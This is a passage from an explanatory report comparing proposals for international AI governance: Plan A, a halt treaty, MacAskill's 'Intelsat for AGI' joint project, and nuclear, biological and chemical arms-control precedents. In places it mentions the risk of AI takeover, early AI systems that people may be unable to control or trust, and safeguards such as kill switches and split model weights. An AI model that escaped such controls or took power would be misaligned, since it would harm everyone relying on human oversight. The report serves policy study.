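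Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall. The AI Futures Project does not treat *Plan A* as final either. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists an arms-control agreement on chips among the alternatives that somebody should work out in detail.

### Who settles disputes?

In the *AI 2040* scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators think this is dangerous because safety tests happen before release, but Chinese regulators disagree. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

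*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an international agreement should give countries a better way to settle such disputes, as the World Trade Organization's procedures are supposed to. Governments would want to know the rules before giving a rival power over much of their economies. China might also destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as to gain an advantage if its economy depended on them less. A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even loose bargaining with full information would improve on the present.

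The reply is fair as a comparison with an unrestrained race. But the deal would give each government a switch that can cripple the other's economy, which the race does not. Without a trusted procedure, an ordinary quarrel could become much more dangerous than with no deal.

Scher and colleagues' draft has clearer rules. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, decides by consensus, and either member can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The head of that body can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

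The two proposals handle deadlock differently. Under the draft treaty, the existing limits stay in force when the two countries disagree. Either country could therefore prolong the halt after the other thought superintelligence was safe. Either could also block lower limits when better algorithms made them necessary, and the halt would slowly stop working. Under Plan A, a disputed project would continue unless the other country objected strongly enough to stop it.

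### What China would gain

Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States. Companies would publish their algorithms, and China's share of the world's computing power would rise from about 8% before the deal to 20% in 2040, while the American share would fall from 80% to 35%. Davidson warns that if a race then resumed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China's industrial strength might help it win, which he thinks could lead to a global dictatorship. But he also thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

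Kokotajlo regards the narrower gap as a benefit. If every leading company is American, one president could take control of them all, and countries such as India would depend on decisions made in Washington and Silicon Valley. People who trust American leadership will see the loss of America's advantage as a drawback even if the deal succeeds, while those who fear any single winner may see it as protection, at least until the deal collapses and several equal rivals start racing.

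China may also think it does not need a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in robots, batteries, electricity generation and much else. A member of the Plan A team answered that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to sign. So generous terms for one country make the deal less attractive to the other, especially if either expects the deal to fail.

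### AI that needs few chips

Controlling data centres would achieve little if somebody discovered how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that researchers would probably find such a method if they could still share ideas freely. The commenter wanted governments to restrict publication of AI research, as they do with nuclear weapons research, and ideally to ban AI research altogether.

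Plan A limits work on algorithms, but it requires companies to publish their research. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims. Another commenter pointed out that if only the United States and China knew of a very efficient method, each could run it in secret without the other finding out. The deal would then depend on both governments being too frightened to use the method.

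Another participant estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, limits on data centres would also slow the search for efficient methods, and a small laboratory would be unlikely to find one. But even one such discovery would be dangerous, and publishing it would increase the danger, because many developers could use it at once and, under Plan A, would have far more chips to run it on. By contrast, a secretive company in a race might keep it to itself for a few months.

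The research ban proposed by Scher and colleagues is a more direct defence, but it would require governments to police ideas and recognise dangerous ones early. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would probably fail if a completely different approach to AI needed very little computation.

### One decade or several

The proposals recommend different delays partly because they differ on whether people can safely use AI to solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade, but he thinks a billion honest, expert-level AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues call this kind of plan a gamble because the early systems might not be capable enough, and people might not be able to control them or trust their answers. Scher and colleagues would therefore halt development before anyone built AI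 that could automate AI research, and wait for people to make progress on alignment.

They also differ on how long governments will cooperate. Alexander wants to hurry mainly because he thinks the deal would probably fall apart within a few decades. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, and other dangers such as engineered pandemics would remain. Under Plan A, governments could raise the capability limit to keep the open projects ahead of a suspected hidden one. A halt would stop everyone else's progress, so a hidden project that needs 15 years would have time to overtake them during a 30-year halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between accepting that danger and abandoning the treaty.

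The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would not stop chip production either. Members would track new chips and let people use them to run existing AI. Some of Davidson's objection therefore applies to the halt as well, although Plan A needs much faster growth in computing power because it relies on vast numbers of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country that broke the treaty might need more than a decade to rebuild. They kept the chips as a compromise so that people could still use today's AI.

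Even so, governments would probably have more warning if a halt collapsed than if Plan A did. After a halt, developers would resume with AI well below the level of the best human experts, and would still have to train better systems before an intelligence explosion could begin. If Plan A collapsed in the late 2030s, AI as good as the best experts would already be running in data centres around the world.

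Kokotajlo says he might support a complete shutdown if it proved more feasible and stable than Plan A. One contributor to *AI 2040* prefers restricting chip supply, and thinks this alone might often gain 15 to 30 years. The camps therefore disagree mostly about predictions, and evidence on verification, alignment and the politics of a deal could narrow the disagreement.

### When a failed agreement is worse than none

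If an agreement collapses before much changes, the world is roughly where it started, perhaps with better inspections and more safety research. But under Plan A, computing power would grow about fivefold a year at first, so after just one year, an intelligence explosion would be two or three times as fast. People would have a year to prepare, but the explosion would then last four to six months instead of a year. That is probably a good trade if they learn a lot during the pause, and a bad one if the most useful safety work is possible only during the explosion.

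Successfully destroying the new data centres would return computing power to its old level, but people would have lost a large part of the economy, and many more countries would know how to build advanced AI. Destroying them over a false alarm would do the same damage without preventing anything. If regulators approved a dangerous system after years of checks, the outcome would be terrible but perhaps no worse than the race would have produced. The failures most likely to be worse than having no agreement are a late collapse of the agreement that leaves the extra chips intact and a reckless hidden project that overtakes everyone else.

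How likely a collapse has to be before the agreement becomes a mistake depends on three risks of catastrophe. Leaving aside delay and abuses of power, the break-even chance of collapse is

(risk without a deal − risk if the deal holds) ÷ (risk after a collapse − risk if the deal holds)

With invented figures, it varies widely:

| Risk without a deal | Risk if the deal holds | Risk after a collapse | Deal is worse if the chance of collapse exceeds |
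|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 5% | 98% | 91% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | Never |

Someone who thinks the present course is fairly safe should therefore want strong evidence that a slowdown will last. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI in a race, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, so for him a slowdown is worth trying even with a substantial risk that it collapses. Preventing a build-up of chips is valuable to both of them because, as the last row shows, if a collapse only restores the original risk, attempting a slowdown cannot raise that risk.

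Governments could also start with a milder measure. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with US domestic regulation. One of his tentative ideas is to require AI companies to use at least 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research and training, which now use perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%, and that China would slow down too because its companies copy so much from American ones. If the rule were repealed, computing power for research would rise about 2.5-fold, much less than the hundredfold increase that could follow a collapse of Plan A in 2033.

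## Could a joint project share power and still deliver?

Governments that doubt they can hold one another back for long could build superintelligence together instead. If they pooled their money, chips and researchers and stopped frontier work everywhere else, their project might get far enough ahead to slow down whenever it needed to. But it would control the world's most powerful technology without a competitor, and might become a world government in practice. Its rules would have to prevent any one member from taking it over, while still letting it work quickly and competently enough to succeed.

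William MacAskill proposes the most concrete design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium founded in 1964. He tentatively thinks it is feasible and desirable, but he expects many of the specifics to be wrong and no longer plans to work on it. He published it partly so that a plan would exist if some event suddenly made governments want one.

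### The terms of Intelsat for AGI

Under MacAskill's proposal, nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. He leaves out China because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join later. Other countries and very large companies could then buy in.

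The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that stay out of frontier training and do not attack members, would share 10%, with half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would do the work under contract, so governments would not have to build their own laboratory.

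Members would need the project's approval to train any model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ operations. That threshold is a thousand times the level at which Scher and colleagues' treaty bans training. Inspectors would also check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

| Feature | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The US has most of the votes and half the data centres | Gives the US a reason to join instead of building AGI alone |
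| Major decisions need two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Stops the US from deciding alone what values AGI has or who gets it |
| Every founder has a kill switch for the data centres | Deters the US from seizing them once AGI exists |
| Founders each hold part of the encrypted model weights | Stops one member from taking the model, and makes theft harder |
| Outsiders in good standing get profits, AI access and promises to respect their sovereignty | Gives them less reason to steal, race or attack |
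| Other outsiders lose all AI-related trade | Deters them from training frontier AI |
| The terms expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner | Avoids fixing permanent rules before people understand AGI |

The physical safeguards are the least certain. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, but a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it. A government that sent troops into a working data centre might copy the model, so the other founders would have to notice and use their kill switches very quickly. The off-switches in Plan A have the same weakness. MacAskill also suspects that the United States would refuse to give eight other countries a kill switch. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those, but then the United States could keep its own share running after a takeover.

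### Who could block what?

The United States could decide most matters alone and give allies influence over only a few major decisions. Those decisions include which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model or release its weights, which countries are in good standing, and any change to the treaty. They also include limits on the AI's constitution, such as a rule that it must not be loyal to any one country or person. Forethought thinks this arrangement would secure most of the benefits of an international project.

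The founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds. Any four founders could block a major decision, and so could the United States alone. An authoritarian American government could not rewrite the AI's constitution by itself, but it could block its allies from amending the treaty to restrain it.

The details of the voting matter. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority alone. Only the rule that two-thirds of the founders must also agree would then constrain it. MacAskill's summary includes that rule, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. This would be easy to fix, but negotiators in a hurry could make similar mistakes.

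### How the original Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, the Kennedy administration wanted a quick victory and influence in developing countries. The telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite system, which would mainly have served rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global network with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat.

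Members invested in the network and voted in proportion to their expected use of it, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, partly because its long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted. New members could dilute that share, but never below 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least one European country. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra share needed fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever, and the United States always needed some allied support. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

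COMSAT ran the system, and other companies competed to build it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The United States had secured favourable terms for Intelsat quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Those systems, and later fibre-optic cables, took much of Intelsat's business. Its members privatised it in 2001, after the Cold War had ended and rich countries had lost interest in supporting it.

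### Where the comparison breaks down

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share a valuable technology it could have built alone, but weaker evidence that a country would share AGI. Armed forces had their own satellites, so Intelsat could remain mostly commercial, whereas AGI would be directly useful for cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. The US government also controlled the rockets that launched satellites, but private companies own nearly all of today's AI chips.

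America's allies have a stronger bargaining position over AGI than they had over Intelsat. European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but realised that they lacked the technology. For AGI, the United States depends on chips from TSMC in Taiwan and chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to withhold such equipment or sell it to China. This leverage might win them better terms, although Forethought notes that negotiations could be slower if the sides are more evenly matched.

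Intelsat also gave its members free access to all its technical information, which would be dangerous with AGI. A reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* objected that a project with many members could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. The reply was that the project could limit its membership, insist on strong security and share only encrypted pieces of the model. Members would also have less reason to build AGI themselves. These measures would help, but the project's own staff would still learn its methods.

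The biggest difference from Intelsat is that AGI could make the leader stronger by the time the interim terms expire. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and Europe accepted unfavourable terms because it expected to bargain from a stronger position later. Five years after AGI, the project might have built superintelligence, and a United States in control of it could ignore its promise to renegotiate. The expiry date would constrain the United States only if it lost something it valued when the terms lapsed, such as access to the model, and if the other founders could still enforce that loss. Competitors also eventually weakened Intelsat, but a project that banned competitors would not face that pressure.

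### Compared with the alternatives

MacAskill compares his project with three others:

| Alternative | Advantages of the joint project | Drawbacks of the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits each country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; perhaps a bigger lead | More bureaucracy, so it may fall behind or handle AI badly; harder to keep secure |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing and more time for safety; perhaps better security | More danger of concentrated and abused power; less innovation |
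| UN-led project | Easier to achieve; gives up less to authoritarian states; less exposed to Security Council deadlock | Weaker legitimacy; China more likely to stay out, raising the danger of a race or a war |

He is confident only about the first comparison. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, he said he was "agnostic and confused" about whether a joint project would be better than regulated companies, and called concentrated power the main worry. He has become more hesitant about the project since first drafting it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly modest, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right about both, there is much less need for a monopoly.

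The joint project is therefore most attractive if the United States would otherwise build AGI as a national project. But campaigning for a joint project could make a national one more likely, because a government persuaded to take over AI development might decide it did not need allies.

MacAskill would limit bureaucracy mainly by letting the United States run the project day to day. But the faster the project can act, the less its other members can restrain it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more gradual approach for an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partnership would start with a pilot, increase investment based on the results, and only then absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Governments could find out whether they worked well together before giving up the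 alternatives, although a short intelligence explosion might not leave time for all the phases.

MacAskill would also accept earlier AGI in return for more control. He wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that it is decisively ahead. If computation for the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, the rate he and Moorhouse give, runs of that size would happen about 9 or 18 months sooner. He thinks time is most valuable once AI can do much of the safety research, a view close to Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

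This is a good trade if the project gets a monopoly. If China or a private company stays close behind, everyone reaches the dangerous period sooner and the project has no time to pause. MacAskill's larger runs would also have to begin fairly soon. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments might struggle to fund one ten times larger.

### Are several democracies safer than one?

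A joint project might be much harder to turn into a dictatorship than a national one. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, illustrate this by supposing that each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders all had to conspire, and their ambitions were independent, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

But leaders' ambitions may not be independent. The same economic crisis or political movement could affect many democracies at once, and the prospect of controlling superintelligence could tempt all their leaders. If there were a 5% chance that something would turn all four towards autocracy, the total risk would be at least 5%, about 30 times the original figure. One commenter on the essay similarly warned that national politics might merge into a single global contest that one faction could win everywhere.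 Another pointed out that no democratic government has faced a situation where officials could seize so much power so quickly.

The calculation also assumes that the leaders need one another's consent. An American president who seized the data centres on American soil would only have to defeat the kill switches. The joint project is probably still safer than a national one, because conspirators would have to overcome foreign governments as well as domestic institutions. But its advantage is likely to be far smaller than the calculated fall from 20% to 0.16%.

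MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that several governments writing an AI's constitution together would each want it to refuse to help with a coup in any of their countries. This gives allies a useful reason to demand limits that a president might not choose alone. But the rule would have to distinguish a coup from a lawful change of government, or it could protect whoever was already in office.

### Whose values would count?

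The nine founding countries have about 750 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill calls this membership unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

He and Hadshar argue that expanding representation from hundreds of millions of people to all 8 billion would add fairly little moral diversity. That step multiplies the number represented by only about ten, whereas going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies it by 100 million. They want diversity because it raises the chance that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful, and because people with different moral views can compromise. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), MacAskill says that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection. He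 adds that people who gain total power are often unusually cruel and no longer have equals to challenge them.

This argument works well if the people represented are a fair sample of humanity. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds some important moral insight. A random 100 million people would include about 100,000 who held it, and adding everyone else would make little difference. But the founders' citizens are not a random sample. A moral view common in India, China or Nigeria but rare in the founding countries could go unheard, however many citizens the founding countries had. Also, nine governments would make the decisions, rather than their citizens, and one of those governments would have most of the votes.

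Counting by multiples also treats representation only as insurance against bad values. If everyone has an equal claim to a say over superintelligence, leaving out more than 7 billion people matters a great deal. The project would also fail Haggstrom's test of majority support worldwide. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals and possibly digital minds, whom neither arrangement would represent. That reduces the advantage of a global democracy, but it doesn't justify excluding people who can speak for themselves.

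They also worry that a global democracy would be more likely to turn authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of a strong leader or the armed forces running their country. In the countries most likely to join a joint project, only 31% did. The difference is real, but respondents were judging their own country's government, not a world authority. China is not among the countries the essay lists, so the survey provides little evidence about the most important country outside the project.

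Not every voting rule would be fair, either. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country might gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore prefer fixed, weighted votes, though they admit that the weights could become very disproportionate as populations changed. India has over a sixth of the world's people, but under Intelsat for AGI it would receive only about 1% of the equity for free.

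China could buy more, but even the whole 23% on sale would not let it block a major decision. It would also have to give up its own frontier training. In return it would get profits, access to some AI systems and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. *AGI and World Government* stresses that such promises must be credible, because countries afraid of a world government might otherwise steal the model or attack. Yet an American-led project with superintelligence could break its promises with few consequences. *The perpetual technological cage* points out that Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons in return for security assurances. It argues that a monopoly on superintelligence would restrict "the means of invention itself", whereas nuclear treaties restrict only means of destruction.

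If China refused to join, the joint project would be much like an alliance taking a unilateral lead. It might limit American power, but it would do little to end the race with China and could make preventive war more likely.

The project could reduce the unfairness by deciding as little as possible at first. MacAskill uses the term "lock-out" for rules that keep later choices open, such as a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Excluded countries could then still take part in that later decision. But someone would have to enforce the ban for decades without using that power to make the decision early.

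### Building helpful AI first

A joint project need not monopolise all advanced AI. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests restricting only very large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. He worries most about AI that can do AI research, because it could start an intelligence explosion and leave little time to solve other problems. Companies could keep building and selling other advanced systems.

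Governments would meanwhile encourage AI that helps people handle rapid change. It might forecast events, compare policies, explain new technologies to officials, find treaties that benefit all sides, or help people think through ethical questions. MacAskill calls these abilities "artificial wisdom". Governments could fund their development with grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy systems that pass certain tests. Some of these systems would benefit a country even if its rival used them, since both sides gain from an AI that finds a good compromise.

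Intelsat gives some historical support to the idea that governments building a technology together can influence what kind they get, at least when they choose early. AT&T's satellites would probably have produced an international network sooner, but they needed expensive ground stations. The US government instead pushed for satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited poorer countries better.

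Separating good AI from bad would be harder. MacAskill thinks supervision is feasible because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. The project could audit their models during training or place its own supervisors inside the companies. He compares an imprecise ban to the law against financial fraud, which works even though nobody can list every kind of fraud in advance. But, as one reader objected, AI that can meaningfully do AI research is hard to define. The same skills in programming and mathematics make a model commercially useful and help it improve other models. A ban might therefore cover many ordinary products, or be too loose to slow research. MacAskill also warns that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things.

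If governments could distinguish the most dangerous AI capability from the rest, they could restrict only that capability to a joint project. The project would then be less oppressive, and companies would have less reason to resist it. But it would still be the only place allowed to develop the most dangerous capability, so the problem of who controls it would remain.

### Agreeing terms before an intelligence explosion

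Governments might refuse to set up a joint project now but accept one when AGI looked imminent. MacAskill proposes a global convention for that moment. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, would declare that an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would have promised in advance to pause frontier development for one month upon that declaration. Other countries that verifiably paused, and did not steal models or attack anyone, could send delegates to help draft treaties.

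Besides AI, the treaties would cover new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, rights for digital beings, and ways to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. The convention could also decide that a joint project should carry out further development. The United States would probably still have the final say, as MacAskill says it largely did over the text of the UN Charter.

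The panel's timing has to be exact, because it must act before any country becomes dominant or AI can seize power, but late enough that politicians take the danger seriously and AI can help with the drafting. One commenter noted that the experts might declare an intelligence explosion that never came, or wait for one while gradual dangers built up. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether the moment has passed.

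Forethought accepts that the plan would not work if the whole transition took only days or weeks, or if the leader were less than a month ahead. The United States seems able to give up a month at present. In October 2026 Forethought argued more generally that the United States has room to slow frontier AI because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Making the treaties last is harder, since the United States might become powerful enough to ignore them soon afterwards. MacAskill suggests that it might choose to keep them anyway, or that the treaties could include means of enforcement. Only enforcement would reassure a country that distrusted the United States.

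A month is also very short for negotiating. Intelsat's interim agreements took two years after Congress passed the law behind them, and the permanent ones took about four years from the first talks to taking effect. A month-long convention could probably only choose between existing drafts. MacAskill expects the promise of a convention to encourage people to prepare such drafts beforehand, but he considers regulating these matters as soon as possible the most compelling alternative to his plan.

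## What do earlier international agreements show?

Nobody has yet coordinated the development of AGI, so predictions about how governments would behave rest partly on how they handled earlier technologies. Intelsat suggests that a leading country will sometimes share a technology with its allies. Weapons treaties are a harder test of cooperation because they involve rivals. Each agreement can be judged by whether it reduced the danger, held back the benefits, or entrenched the powers that wrote the rules.

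### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for international ownership of a dangerous technology never went ahead. In March 1946, a group of American experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a UN agency should own the world's uranium and thorium and do all dangerous nuclear work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the group thought inspections alone would not be enough. The agency would spread its reactors across several countries so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

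Countries could still run nuclear power stations on fuel that the agency had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. The experts were wrong to believe this was possible. An AI agreement that allowed supposedly harmless systems could be based on a similar mistake.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN. In a speech quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch called the decision a choice "between the quick and the dead". He also changed the plan, removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatening violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Americans could therefore have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the plan. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace,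 objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining strengths, its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, and that the plan made it reveal both first.

The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect and to let each country punish its own violators. This would have disarmed the United States without giving it a reliable way to catch a secret Soviet programme. In December 1946 Baruch's plan won ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

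Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was determined to have a bomb and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Many American officials expected the United States to stay ahead for years, and one war plan assumed that the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for an American attack on the Soviet Union.

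Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal might have been possible if the two countries had been equally strong. This counts against Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's hope that a large lead would make rivals easier to negotiate with. A rival has good reason to suspect that the leader's proposed terms will preserve the lead.

The plan also gave hawks a demand to enforce. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the plan. Los Alamos National Laboratory, however, credits the plan with a lasting influence on nuclear safeguards.

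### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, aimed for much less. The United Nations (2026) counts 191 members. Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons but promise to pursue disarmament. The others promise not to acquire any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear programmes.

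Supporters often compare the number of nuclear-armed countries with the number President Kennedy feared in March 1963. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes his remarks.

| Date | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 |
| 1970, as Kennedy feared | 10 |
| Later in the 1970s, as Kennedy feared | 15 to 25 |
| 2026 | 9 |

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, many experts credit the treaty for this difference. But Yusuf (2016) points out that forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons have often been wrong. If only 12 countries would otherwise have built them, rather than 25, then something stopped three countries, not 16. Kennedy also had a reason to stress the danger, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time.

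Factors other than the treaty also held countries back. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed's view that Sweden and Switzerland gave up on the bomb because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil because the Cold War had ended. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece, argues that American promises to defend allies did far more than the treaty to stop the bomb from spreading. It says four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty, although one of them, Israel, probably had its first ones before the treaty took effect in 1970.

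Only one country, North Korea, has built nuclear weapons after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. Of the four countries that never joined, India, Israel and Pakistan have them, and South Sudan does not. This difference can't show how much the treaty helped, because countries that wanted nuclear weapons had an obvious reason to stay out. The treaty probably did help, because it assured governments that their neighbours were not arming and gave other countries grounds to act against those that were.

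The IAEA has found six members in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Inspectors missed most of Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War because they had visited only the sites Iraq declared. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret work in 2002. Data centre inspectors would also need a way to look for undeclared sites.

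The treaty has entrenched the five nuclear powers' position. It recognises as nuclear powers only countries that tested a weapon before 1967, and members cannot amend it without the consent of all five. It originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without agreement. A dispute between the United States and Iran blocked consensus, but the five powers also resisted new steps towards disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

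An expiry date, like the one MacAskill wants for a joint AGI project, is therefore only partial protection. Intelsat's members cut the American share of the vote when its interim terms ran out, but the NPT's members kept the inequality in their treaty when its initial term ended, in part because most of them preferred an unfair treaty to none. Countries that depended on an AGI treaty for their safety might make the same choice.

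### Did safety rules hold back nuclear power?

The NPT allows civilian nuclear power, and the IAEA helps its members develop it. People who say that caution deprived the world of cheap, clean energy usually blame national regulators. Matthew Barnett, for example, uses the American nuclear industry to show how tighter rules can have the same effect as a ban.

American reactors became much more expensive from the 1970s onwards, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers were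 up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

Regulators could still be partly responsible, because a rule that changes halfway through construction also causes delays and extra supervision. But electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive. France built more than 50 reactors and got most of its electricity from them, so a country could regulate nuclear power and still expand it.

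Rules and costs probably both mattered. For AI, the case is a warning about licences that become steadily harder to get, which a country could introduce with or without a treaty. It is less relevant to a halt, which would forbid the most capable systems. The NPT is more like an agreement that restricts only the most dangerous uses of AI, although the same AI system can have both safe and dangerous uses, just as uranium enrichment can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

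### Cheating without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only when scientists defected, starting in 1989. The United States had ended its own programme before the treaty and complied with the ban while the Soviet Union violated it.

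Members have since tried to add inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposal partly because inspectors might learn companies' secrets, and AI companies could make the same objection.

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this convention and the NPT as the best precedents for a binding AI agreement. The contrast with biological weapons supports that view, but chemical weapons were easier to give up than AGI would be, because armies found them of limited use. Any government that takes AGI seriously expects it to be extremely useful.

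### Agreements that collapsed

New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, broke down even though it provided for inspections. The inspections paused during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine, although both countries said they would respect the limits.

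New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September.

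The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. Arms control accompanied this fall, but most of it came as the Cold War ended, when Washington and Moscow wanted smaller arsenals anyway. A treaty on AI might also work best when relations are good and then break down over an unrelated war. The consequences of a breakdown could come sooner than with nuclear weapons, because companies could restart a large training run almost at once, while building thousands of warheads takes years.

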